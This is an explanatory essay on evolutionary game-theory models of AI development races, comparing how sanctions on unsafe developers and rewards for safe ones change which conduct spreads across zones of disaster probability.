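# Rewarding Safe Developers or Sanctioning Unsafe Ones in Technology Races

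## The race between safe and unsafe developers

In a technology race, several developers work towards the same goal, and the first to reach it takes most of the gain. Firms race for patents, new medicines and vaccines, and companies and states race to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Precautions slow developers down. For example, a drug company that runs its clinical trials in full reaches the market later than a rival that skimps on them. Developers who skip safety work therefore tend to pull ahead, and careful developers who see this have a reason to drop their own precautions to keep up.

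A government that wants developers to take more precautions can sanction those who skip them or reward those who take them. Sanctions slow unsafe developers down by fining them, exposing them or cutting them off from collaborators. Rewards such as money, staff or knowledge help safe developers move faster. Both policies narrow the gap in speed between the two groups.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) argued that the choice between rewarding safe developers and sanctioning unsafe ones matters a good deal. They compared the two incentives in a game-theoretic model and found that sanctions can suppress worthwhile risk-taking, while rewards did not. Rewards therefore look like the safer choice when people do not yet know how dangerous a technology is. The comparison builds on an earlier model by the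 same four researchers, and the case for or against their conclusion depends largely on that model's assumptions about who loses in a disaster and what counts as a good outcome.

### The rules of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced the earlier model in *To regulate or not*, which later work usually dates to 2020. They used theory because data on the AI race are scarce. They framed the game around AI, but the mathematics is not specific to it.

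Two developers compete over a series of rounds. In each round, each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost c and limit a developer to a speed of 1, while a developer that ignores them avoids the cost and moves at a speed of s > 1, called the speed advantage. If s = 1.5, an unsafe developer takes three steps in the time a safe one takes two.

Money comes in from two places. In every round the developers sell whatever they have built so far, in a market worth b per round, and they divide that market in proportion to their speeds. At the finish there is a large prize, B. The developer who arrives first takes all of it, and two who arrive together split it. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs only W/s. (In the 2021 version the length of the race is random, and W is the expected number of rounds.)

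A developer that ignored precautions in every round has a probability p_r, the disaster probability, of losing everything it gained. The risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so a developer that ignored precautions in half the rounds faces half the risk, and one that never ignored them faces none. Only the developer that caused the disaster bears the loss.

For a single round, leaving the prize and the danger aside, the payoffs to a developer are these:

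| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. In each round, a safe developer then earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Unsafe conduct is therefore *strictly dominant*, meaning that it earns more whatever the rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play a version of the same game, attributes the game's tension to the fact that unsafe conduct dominates within each round, while its risk counts against it only over the race as a whole.

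To get at the whole race, Han and colleagues compare developers who are safe in every round with developers who are unsafe in every round, and average each one's winnings over the rounds it took:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) |

Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize. If a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns only its small share of the market, while the unsafe one takes the whole prize in fewer rounds, provided that no disaster strikes. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, the payoffs in the top row are 51 and 0.6. Those in the bottom row are 152.4 and 77, both multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The prize is much larger than the other terms in these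 calculations, and the next two results depend on this.

### When safety pays, and when it spreads

Suppose first that the two developers could agree on how to behave. They would compare what a safe pair earns with what an unsafe pair earns, and choose safety if

B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2).

When the prize is large, the terms in b and c hardly matter. Dropping them and cancelling B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, or

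p_r > 1 − 1/s.

If skipping precautions makes every developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the developers as a group do better by skipping them as long as the chance of losing everything is below about a third. If it makes them twice as fast (s = 2), that threshold rises to a half.

This surprisingly high tolerance for risk comes from how the model counts winnings. The prize is the same size whether a safe pair or an unsafe pair wins it. The unsafe pair gains only time, which affects the payoffs because Han and colleagues divide the winnings by the number of rounds played. If one counts winnings per race instead, each developer in an unsafe pair expects about (1 − p_r) × B/2, against B/2 in a safe pair, and safety is better at practically any disaster probability. Counting per round makes sense if a developer who finishes early can go straight on to another race, or if society gains from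 having the technology sooner. It is harder to defend for a prize that comes only once. The 2021 paper's whole argument about sanctions going too far depends on this choice, because it requires a range of risk in which unsafe development is the better outcome.

The second question is what developers will do when each looks after itself, since developers in a race usually can't agree on how to behave. Han and colleagues answer it with evolutionary game theory. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces the method to work on animal contests by the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Players copy whoever is doing well, so they don't have to work out their best move.

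In the race model there is a population of, say, 100 developers who meet in pairs. From time to time one of them looks at another's average payoff and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect whether one developer copies another's strategy. At β = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a developer who earns 10 less than the one it compares itself with copies that developer's strategy about 73% of the time. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

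Because those spontaneous changes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one of two states, everyone safe or everyone unsafe. What matters is which state is easier to break out of. Imagine that everyone is unsafe and one developer turns safe. There is some probability that its example catches on until the whole population is safe. There is also some probability that a lone unsafe developer converts a safe population. The strategy with the better odds of taking over in this way is *risk-dominant*. In a large population, finding it takes only a simple test: let each strategy face safe and unsafe rivals equally often, and see which earns more. Safety is risk-dominant if

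payoff(safe vs safe) + payoff(safe vs unsafe) > payoff(unsafe vs safe) + payoff(unsafe vs unsafe).

With a large prize, the left side is half a prize, since a safe developer splits it with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. The right side is one and a half prizes, the whole of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, won s times as fast and kept with probability 1 − p_r. One and a half is three times a half, so the condition becomes 1 > 3s × (1 − p_r), or

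p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 this threshold is 0.78, far above the 0.33 at which safety becomes better for the group. The two thresholds divide the range of disaster probabilities into three zones.

| Zone | Disaster probability at s = 1.5 | Better for the developers as a group | Spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance zone | above 0.78 | safe | safe |
| Dilemma zone | 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe |
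| Innovation zone | below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe |

When the probability of disaster is 0.6, well inside the dilemma zone, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each, so both prefer the outcome where both are safe. But if one turns unsafe while its rival stays safe, the unsafe developer earns about 61 and the safe one earns 0.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

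The problem is milder nearer the top of the zone. At 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival gets a payoff of 51 by staying safe and about 46 by defecting, so it has no reason to defect if it trusts the rival. Developers defect here because they doubt their rivals, and being the only safe developer still yields almost nothing. The main obstacle to safety changes from temptation to mistrust at 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here, and a credible promise should help more above that point than below it.

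Even in the compliance zone, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones does badly. At 0.9 it earns 0.6, but it would earn nearly 8 if it were unsafe too. Safety wins unaided in this zone in the sense that a population drifts towards safety over the long run, though any single race may still go the other way.

Han and colleagues argue that only the dilemma zone calls for a policy that changes what developers do. In the compliance zone there is nothing to correct, although some encouragement might help developers who are slow to notice what works. In the innovation zone such a policy reduces welfare, measured in the model as the developers' average payoff. At a disaster probability of 0.1, an unsafe pair earns about 69 each and a safe pair 51, so a government that enforced safety would reduce their payoffs by roughly a quarter. The later papers use "over-regulation" to mean suppressing unsafe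 development in this zone.

### Why tit-for-tat does not help

Tit-for-tat is a well-known remedy for the prisoner's dilemma when the same two players meet repeatedly. Each player cooperates first, then copies the other's previous move. This often sustains cooperation because a player who cheats gains once and then faces retaliation in later rounds.

Han and colleagues added a third kind of developer, one who starts out safe and from the second round on copies its rival's previous move. Two such developers stay safe throughout and split the prize. Against an always-unsafe rival, the copier falls behind in the first round, then moves at the same speed as its rival, so the gap never changes. With s = 1.5, it finishes half a step behind and loses the entire prize. It earns just under 2 per round, more than the 0.6 of a developer who stays safe to the end, while its rival earns about 152 if no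 disaster occurs.

Retaliation works in the ordinary repeated game because one bad round is a small part of the total. In this race, the first round determines who gets nearly all of the payoff, so by the time a tit-for-tat player can retaliate, there is little left to withhold. The threshold for safety to spread stays at exactly 1 − 1/(3s). In the 2021 paper, Han and colleagues give this as their reason for turning to outside incentives. Tit-for-tat would probably do better in a race with some luck, since a difference of half a step in a hundred would no longer decide the outcome, but the disaster is the only random element in the model.

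A developer can also start by developing unsafely and then copy its rival, a strategy the early papers left out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added this strategy in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, after 338 people played a short version of the race. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their rival had just done so.

### More rivals, uneven rivals, a distant prize

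Adding competitors makes things worse. With N developers in the race, the group's threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because everyone's share of the prize shrinks by the same factor whether they are all safe or all unsafe. The threshold for safety to spread rises to

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The sum H_N comes from the unsafe developers' winnings. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. A safe developer gets a share only if all N are safe, and that share is 1/N. For two developers, the formula reduces to the 3s of the simple model. At s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five, and the dilemma zone then covers most of the range. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is unsafe, in which case the safe ones get none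 of the prize.

These results assume that any developer may compete with any other. Real firms compete with only some of the others, except for a few large ones that compete with nearly all. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) modelled the race on networks in which developers compete with their neighbours and imitate them. The results were almost the same on a regular grid, where every developer has four neighbours or every developer has eight. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a handful of rivals and a few hubs have very many, safe conduct survived at disaster probabilities where it had died out before. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

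That improvement depends on adding up a developer's payoffs over all its races. A hub that runs in fifty races collects fifty payoffs and looks very successful, so other developers copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the network behaved much like the uniform population again. The improvement therefore largely disappears if developers copy the firm with the best return per market rather than the biggest firm.

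In the same simulations, hubs had considerable influence over other developers. When the prize was near, hubs tended towards safety without intervention, and making a few of them always act safely led many others to do the same. In the innovation zone, this intervention did little harm because most of the remaining developers continued at full speed. That might reassure a regulator with limited information, if it could identify the hubs.

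Pushing the prize far into the future changes the game more than either of these extensions. If the race lasts a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers care mainly about what they earn from the market each round. In this version, Han and colleagues also let an outsider detect unsafe conduct with some probability, and a developer who is caught earns nothing that round. Detection hardly matters when the prize is near, which is why the 2021 paper drops it. With no detection and the usual values of b, c and s, safety is better for the group once the disaster probability passes 0.5, but always-safe developers can compete with unsafe ones only above 0.64. Tit-for-tat, previously useless, can compete with them from 0.25 upwards, because a developer who falls half a step behind no longer loses much.

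Between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is reversed, and conditional safety spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this case should encourage risk-taking, and that closer monitoring can lower welfare. The advice to restrain unsafe developers applies to races for a large prize that can be won soon, and the 2021 comparison of sanctions and rewards covers only such races.

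### An idealisation without data

The values of b, c, B and W are illustrative, and Han and colleagues do not estimate the speed advantage or the disaster probability for any actual race. The formulas show how and why the zones change. The innovation zone widens when cutting corners gives a larger speed advantage, and the dilemma zone widens when there are more rivals. A figure such as 0.78 comes from setting s at 1.5, so it depends on that assumption.

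The model also makes simplifications that its makers acknowledge. It leaves out the possibility that a scandal over unsafe work could reduce public trust in the technology and so lengthen the race for everybody. It includes only one race, though a goal as broad as general-purpose AI might take several, each on its own timescale. In the main results, developers are either wholly safe or wholly unsafe, while a real firm can be careful about some things and careless about others.

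The upper threshold assumes that developers imitate whoever earns more, and the evidence that people do this is mixed. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people, mostly students, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on small grids for 50 rounds. Some could see their neighbours' earnings, while others could see only their neighbours' moves. Overall cooperation was about the same in both groups, falling from around half to around 30% within ten rounds. But players who could see earnings tended to copy a more successful neighbour, and did so more often the wider the gap in earnings. The earlier experiments that Grujić and Lenaerts review had conflicting results. Their study gives the imitation rule some support among students playing for a few euros, but it is unclear how well the rule describes a company's board, which may know little about what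 a rival's safety work costs or saves.

A regulator would find p_r the hardest value to estimate. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a new technology are difficult to predict until it is well developed and widely used. A government that waits to learn which zone it is in will often act too late, since the race may already be over. One that acts early has to choose between sanctions and rewards without knowing whether, by the model's measure, it should want to stop unsafe development.

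## Sanctions that slow unsafe developers

Tit-for-tat fails in the race because a developer who copies an unsafe rival can match the rival's speed but can't reduce it. In their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues added a sanctioner, a developer who takes precautions in every round and slows down any rival who skipped them in the round before.

In the first round, the sanctioner moves at speed 1 and its unsafe rival at speed s. After seeing what the rival did, the sanctioner cuts the rival's speed by s_β from the second round on. This takes effort, which reduces the sanctioner's own speed by s_α. For the rest of the race, the unsafe developer moves at a constant speed of s − s_β and the sanctioner at a constant speed of 1 − s_α. Either speed can fall to zero, which means no progress, or below zero, which means the sanction destroys work already done. Against a safe rival, the sanctioner imposes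 no sanction and earns the same as any safe developer.

An unsafe developer stays unsafe in every round of a race, however severe the sanction. Sanctions change behavior only between races, by reducing what unsafe developers earn, which makes others less likely to copy them.

Han and colleagues' real-world examples of sanctions include reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to share knowledge or collaborate with companies that don't hold to the same principles. They add that a developer might slow a competitor for bad reasons, for instance with a cyberattack, but they leave this out of their model, where only safe developers impose sanctions, and only in response to unsafe conduct.

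### When the sanction costs as much as it inflicts

Suppose first that the sanctioner loses as much speed as it takes away, so that s_α = s_β. If this amount is smaller than s, the unsafe developer still wins. Both have slowed down by the same amount, so it is still the faster of the two. But it wins later. After the first round it has W − s steps left, which it covers at a speed of s − s_α, so the race takes

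r = (W − s)/(s − s_α) + 1 = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds.

The test for risk dominance is the same as before. When the prize is large, a sanctioner's only sizeable income is half a prize against another sanctioner, won over W rounds. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize in r rounds against a sanctioner and half a prize in W/s rounds against another unsafe developer, and keeps either with probability 1 − p_r. Sanctioners are therefore risk-dominant if

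B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (B/r + sB/(2W)).

Multiplying both sides by 2W/B and rearranging gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The formula is correct at both extremes. With no sanction, r is W/s, so 2W/r is 2s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), the old boundary between the dilemma zone and the compliance zone. As the sanction approaches s, the race grows endlessly long, 2W/r approaches zero, and the threshold falls toward 1 − 1/s, the bottom of the dilemma zone. In a long race, the threshold is very close to 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α), which is easier to use.

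With s = 1.5 and W = 100, sanctions of different strengths have these effects:

| Speed lost by each developer | Rounds the unsafe developer needs to finish | Sanctioners spread above a disaster probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | never finishes | 0.33 |

In the middle row, an unsafe developer slowed from 1.5 to 0.5 needs 99/0.5 = 198 rounds, so 2W/r is about 1.01 and the threshold is 1 − 1/2.51, or about 0.60. The sanctioner itself stops completely, but it still pays for precautions while selling nothing.

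In the last row, neither developer ever finishes. The sanctioner earns −c per round and its rival earns nothing. Each strategy then gains only from meetings with its own kind, so the strategy that earns more when paired with itself spreads. The same comparison determines which outcome is better for the developers as a group, so the threshold stops at exactly 1 − 1/s. A sanction with equal cost and effect can close the whole dilemma zone, at least by this test, but it can't reach into the innovation zone however strong it is. Han and colleagues recommend making such sanctions as strong as possible.

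### Why an expensive sanction still helps

In most models of cooperation, spending one unit to take one unit from someone else would be a bad bargain. These models usually use the public-goods game, in which members of a group pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. A one-for-one fine leaves the payoff gap between punisher and free-rider unchanged, and imitation depends on that gap, so the size of the fine relative to its cost matters a great deal. In simulations with six combinations of cost and fine, *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons* found that cooperation evolved more easily when the fine was larger and punishing cost less.

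Han and colleagues present the race as an exception because strong sanctions can improve safety in it even when they are very inefficient. In their model, a sanction slows both the developer that imposes it and its target, but the two lose very different amounts from the same slowdown. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival will lose the race anyway, so by slowing down it gives up only its small share of the market.

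At a disaster probability of 0.75, with s_α = s_β = 1, sanctioning lowers the safe developer's payoff from 0.6 per round to about −1 and its unsafe rival's from about 38 to 14. The sanctioner gives up 1.6 to inflict a loss of more than 24, which would count as extremely efficient punishment in a public-goods game. The exception therefore arises partly because the sanction is measured in speed rather than payoff. A developer that is bound to lose gives up little payoff by slowing down, whereas one with some chance of winning would lose much more from the same sanction.

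At 0.75, the sanction also changes which strategy spreads. If an ordinary safe developer and an unsafe one each face one safe rival and one unsafe rival, the safe developer's payoffs total 51.6 and the unsafe developer's about 57, so unsafe conduct spreads. If sanctioners replace the ordinary safe developers, they collect about 50 and the unsafe developers only 33, so sanctioning spreads instead.

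### What happens in the simulations

Risk dominance compares two strategies at a time. Han and colleagues also simulated populations that could contain ordinary safe developers, unsafe developers and sanctioners, with s_α = s_β = 1. The population spent its time as follows:

| Zone (disaster probability) | Everyone unsafe | Everyone safe, no sanctions | Everyone a sanctioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance zone (0.9) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
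| Dilemma zone (0.75) | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Innovation zone (0.25) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the compliance zone, unsafe conduct was already at a disadvantage, and the population spends equal time in each of the two safe strategies because there is nobody to sanction. In the innovation zone, this sanction does no harm by the model's measure. The sanction improves safety in the dilemma zone, where a population without sanctioners would be unsafe more than 90% of the time.

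Unsafe conduct still survives there a third of the time because the population cycles. Sanctioners first displace unsafe developers. Once everyone is safe, sanctioners and ordinary safe developers earn the same, so the population can drift by chance from one to the other. Ordinary safe developers do not sanction unsafe ones, so when they make up the population, unsafe developers take over again.

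Roberts (2013) explains in *When Punishment Pays* that punishment is itself a public good, since those who never punish also benefit when free-riders start to cooperate. Similarly, ordinary safe developers in the race benefit from a safe population without ever sanctioning anyone. Sanctioning is only a small burden on those who do it, but nothing keeps them in the population once they have succeeded.

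The figure of 34% also depends on how closely developers follow payoffs, which is set by β. In these simulations β was 0.01, so a developer who sees a rival earning 10 more copies that rival only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When Han and colleagues raised β to 0.1, sanctions did much worse. With a sanction that stops both developers completely (s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3) and a disaster probability of 0.75, the population was unsafe 72% of the time, compared with 26% at the lower β.

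Sanctioners probably do badly because they start at a disadvantage. A lone sanctioner among unsafe developers earns about −1 while the others earn 19, so sanctioning seldom lasts if everyone copies whoever earns more. With s_α = s_β = 1, sanctioners have to make up about 35% of the population before they earn more than unsafe developers. Ordinary safe developers need 59%, so sanctioners have a lower threshold, but someone still has to get the first third of the population to sanction.

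*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, found a similar result. It set β at 1, so that developers almost always copy a rival with a clearly higher payoff. With s_α = s_β = 1, unsafe conduct remained common over a large part of the dilemma zone. In this model, a sanction that slows the sanctioner as much as its target is better than none, but it works reliably only where rivals' payoffs have little influence on developers.

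### How sanctions go too far

Suppose instead that the sanction now slows the sanctioner by only 0.3 but still takes 1 off the rival's speed. From the second round on, the sanctioner moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5. The unsafe developer is half a step ahead after the first round, and the sanctioner closes that gap in two and a half rounds. The sanctioner reaches the finish after about 142 rounds, while its rival would have needed 198.

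The sanctioner now takes the whole prize, earning about 71.5 per round against an unsafe rival, who earns less than 2. The disaster probability does not affect this result, because the unsafe developer loses the race whether or not its technology would have failed. Even at a disaster probability of zero, a sanctioner who faces both kinds of rival once collects 122.5 in total, compared with 78.7 for an unsafe developer. Sanctioners are risk-dominant in all three zones.

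In the dilemma zone, this is what a regulator would want. In the innovation zone, it is over-regulation. At a disaster probability of 0.1, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is a sanctioner | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioner | 51 | 71.5 |
| Unsafe | 1.7 | 69.3 |

A developer earns more by sanctioning, whatever its rival does, but two sanctioners earn only 51 each, while two unsafe developers would earn 69.3 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but with the roles exchanged, because safe conduct backed by a sanction is now the selfish choice that leaves both developers worse off. A sanctioner does well among unsafe developers because it can slow them down and win the prize instead. Once every developer sanctions, they all move slowly and none has an unsafe rival to slow down. The payoffs don't depend on the sanctioner's motives, so a saboteur with the same power to slow its rivals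 would earn the same.

The boundary between a sanction that helps a little and one that takes over completely is sharp. Leaving aside the small head start from the first round, the sanctioner overtakes its rival if 1 − s_α > s − s_β, or

s_β − s_α > s − 1.

To win the race, a sanctioner must slow the unsafe developer by more than the sanctioner's own slowdown plus the speed the unsafe developer gains by skipping precautions. That gain is 0.5 when s = 1.5, so if the sanctioner's slowdown, s_α, is 0.3, the unsafe developer's slowdown, s_β, must exceed 0.8. If s_β is just under 0.8, the unsafe developer still wins, and sanctioners spread only when the probability of disaster is above about 0.66. If s_β is just over 0.8, sanctioners spread even when there is no danger.

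Changing how much of its own speed the sanctioner gives up can have the same sudden effect. If s_β is 1, it makes practically no difference whether the sanctioner gives up 1 or 0.6, because in both cases it loses the race and its rival needs 198 rounds. If it gives up only 0.4, it wins. Anything that reduces the speed lost by imposing sanctions, such as a public channel for reporting misconduct, could therefore move a race from too little restraint to too much without making the sanctions harsher. The change is abrupt because the faster developer always wins the entire prize. It would be more gradual if luck also affected who won.

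It is hard to know which side of the boundary real sanctions fall on. A refusal to collaborate probably slows both companies by a similar amount, since each loses a partner. A report to the press might barely slow the company that makes it but set its rival back a year. Han and colleagues don't estimate s_α or s_β for either kind of sanction.

Their simulations agree with this account. When they varied s_α and s_β separately, sanctions never disturbed the safe outcome in the compliance zone. In the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct fell most when s_α was small and s_β large, and the same combinations suppressed it in the innovation zone. The follow-up study, which used s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, found safe conduct widespread over a large part of the innovation zone. Han and colleagues also found over-regulation there when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. Reducing the institution's cut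 in speed from 1 to 0.5 made over-regulation less severe but left more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

In ordinary cooperation games, cooperation is always the better outcome, so even a fine that is too heavy pushes people the right way. In the race, the better outcome depends on the disaster probability. *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2021) concludes that this makes rewards and sanctions much harder to apply correctly than in the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game. It suggests sanctioning only developers who had promised to be safe, so that a regulator wouldn't need to know which zone a race is in.

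### What the sanction achieves if time doesn't matter

All of these results measure winnings per round. A sanction that greatly slows the developer imposing it doesn't stop the unsafe developer from winning or make the winner's technology less dangerous. With s_α = s_β = 1, an unsafe developer still wins the prize with the same disaster probability, but after 198 rounds instead of 67. The entire improvement from 0.78 to 0.60 comes from spreading the prize over more rounds.

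The improvement disappears if one counts winnings per race. Safety then spreads when the probability of disaster exceeds about two thirds, with or without the sanction, as long as the unsafe developer eventually finishes first. But the powerful sanction that burdens the sanctioner little works under either way of counting, because it changes who wins. Counting per race also removes its drawback, because almost no innovation zone is left to over-regulate.

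The choice between the two sanctions therefore depends on how much an early finish is worth. Someone who thinks finishing sooner is worth a good deal has reason to worry about sanctions that let safe developers win. Someone who cares mainly about whether the winner was careful would want those sanctions and have little use for one that only delays a careless winner.

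## Rewards that speed up safe developers

In the 2021 paper, Han and colleagues introduced a rewarder, a developer who takes precautions in every round and helps any rival who did the same in the round before. This help, which might be general support, shared knowledge or borrowed staff, raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers the rewarder's own speed by s_α. These rewards take effect only when two safe developers meet, unlike a sanction, which takes effect when a safe developer meets an unsafe one.

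Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at a speed of 1 + s_β − s_α. When a rewarder meets an unsafe rival, it has no safe conduct to reward, and it does not slow the rival down. The rewarder keeps its speed of 1, loses the race and earns 0.6 per round, like an ordinary safe developer.

### How much a reward has to give

Since rewarders lose to unsafe developers, any prize money they make in this comparison comes from races against each other. Two rewarders finish together after W/(1 + s_β − s_α) rounds and split the prize, so each earns about (1 + s_β − s_α) × B/(2W) per round. (This leaves out the slower first round and assumes that the two make some progress.) An unsafe developer earns what it would have earned without rewards: sB/W against a rewarder and sB/(2W) against another unsafe developer, both multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Rewarders are risk-dominant if

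(1 + s_β − s_α) × B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W).

Cancelling B/(2W) gives

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Only the difference between s_β and s_α matters here. With s = 1.5, it has these effects:

| Speed received minus speed given up | Speed of two rewarders | Each one's payoff per round | Rewarders are risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 76 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 0.56 |
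| 1.5 | 2.5 | 126 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 151 | 0.33 |

A reward achieves nothing if it slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, because two developers who reward each other each lose exactly the speed they gain. Sanctions, however, can lower the threshold even when they slow the sanctioning developer as much as the one sanctioned.

Sharing knowledge could plausibly help the recipient more than it sets back the giver, since a developer can share a testing method and keep using it. It is more doubtful that lending staff would do the same, because an engineer who is working for a rival is not working for the developer that lent them.

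Han and colleagues model an effective reward with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3. Two safe developers who reward each other move at 2.5, well above the unsafe developer's 1.5, and the threshold falls to 0.44. This reward is very generous. A safe developer who receives it without returning it moves at 4 instead of 1, while the rewarder's speed drops to −0.5, which means the rewarder loses ground every round.

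The improvement comes entirely from finishing sooner. Two rewarders split the same prize as two ordinary safe developers, but after 40 rounds instead of 100. The improvement disappears if one counts winnings per race, as it does with a sanction that only delays an unsafe winner.

### Why rewarders stay rare

An ordinary safe developer can accept a reward and give none. At a disaster probability of 0.75, with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, Han and colleagues' payoff formulas give:

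| | Rival is ordinary safe | Rival is unsafe | Rival is a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
| Unsafe | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| Rewarder | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

A safe developer never gains by giving rewards. When its rival gives rewards, the developer earns 401 by giving none and 126 by rewarding in return. With a safe rival that gives no rewards, it earns 51 by also giving none and 1 by giving them. Against an unsafe rival, its payoff is the same either way. Safe developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because two that reward each other earn more than two that don't, but each could earn even more by withholding its reward.

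Rewards and sanctions both face what theorists call the second-order free-rider problem. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* notes that incentives seem only to shift the puzzle from why people cooperate to why they reward or punish. The problem is severe for rewarders but mild for sanctioners.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, explain the difference between rewarding and punishing using a prisoner's dilemma. If a share y of the population defects, a punisher earns less than a plain cooperator by y times the cost of punishing, and a rewarder earns less by (1 − y) times the cost of rewarding. As cooperation spreads, the punisher's loss shrinks while the rewarder's grows, reaching its maximum when everyone cooperates.

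One solution is to reward those who give rewards. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2015) compared 24 combinations of incentives in a donation game, where one player can give up some of their own payoff to help another. Some combinations rewarded or punished players only for how they treated others in the game, while some also rewarded or punished them for giving or withholding incentives. Rewards for cooperators could produce lasting cooperation only if players also had an incentive to give those rewards and enough players gave incentives at the start.

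The rewarders in the race have no such protection, because they keep helping a rival who never helps them. Suppose instead that a rewarder stopped as soon as its rival failed to reciprocate. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the free-rider would get one round of help, which would still be enough to win the whole prize. But it would cover the remaining distance at a speed of 1 and earn about 104 per round, less than the 126 of two developers who kept helping each other. Firms that exchange knowledge under a contract are more like this conditional rewarder than the rewarders in the model, so free-riders may displace rewarders less easily in practice than in the model.

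### How rare rewarders help safety spread

Rewarders can reduce unsafe conduct even though they are rarely a large share of the population. When s_β exceeds s_α by enough, the population cycles from ordinary safe developers to unsafe ones, then to rewarders, and then back to the start.

With the payoffs in the last table, a lone unsafe developer in a safe population earns 38 while the others earn 51, so it usually fails to spread. But developers sometimes copy a less successful rival, and once fewer than 59% of them are safe, the unsafe ones earn more, so the population eventually becomes unsafe.

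Once a population has become unsafe, ordinary safe developers find it very hard to take over again, because they would need to get back to 59% of the population. Rewarders need only about 18%, because they earn so much from each other. At β = 0.01, a lone rewarder is dozens of times more likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone ordinary safe developer.

The rewarders' success doesn't last, because a single free-rider among them earns about 400 while they earn 126, and its strategy takes over the whole population more than nine times in ten. Everyone is then safe, but nobody gives rewards. Han and colleagues call rewarders a catalyst because they help the population out of unsafe conduct and then disappear.

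This seems to contradict Okada and colleagues, who found that rewards without further incentives never lead to cooperation. The results differ because, once the rewarders have gone, a defector in a donation game always earns more than the plain cooperators around it, whereas an unsafe developer in a technology race with a disaster probability of 0.75 earns less than the safe developers around it. Cooperation in the donation game therefore collapses at once, while safety in the race can last for a while without rewards.

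That holds only in the upper part of the dilemma zone, above 0.67, where mistrust rather than temptation keeps developers from being safe. At 0.5, a lone unsafe developer among ordinary safe ones earns about 76, compared with their 51, so unsafe conduct spreads immediately. Rewarders are still risk-dominant over unsafe developers there, since 0.5 is above their threshold of 0.44, but free-riders replace the rewarders, unsafe developers replace the free-riders, and the population spends almost all its time unsafe. The threshold therefore makes this reward look much more effective than it is. Han and colleagues' simulated example of the dilemma zone, at 0.75, is in the part where rewards have the best chance of working.

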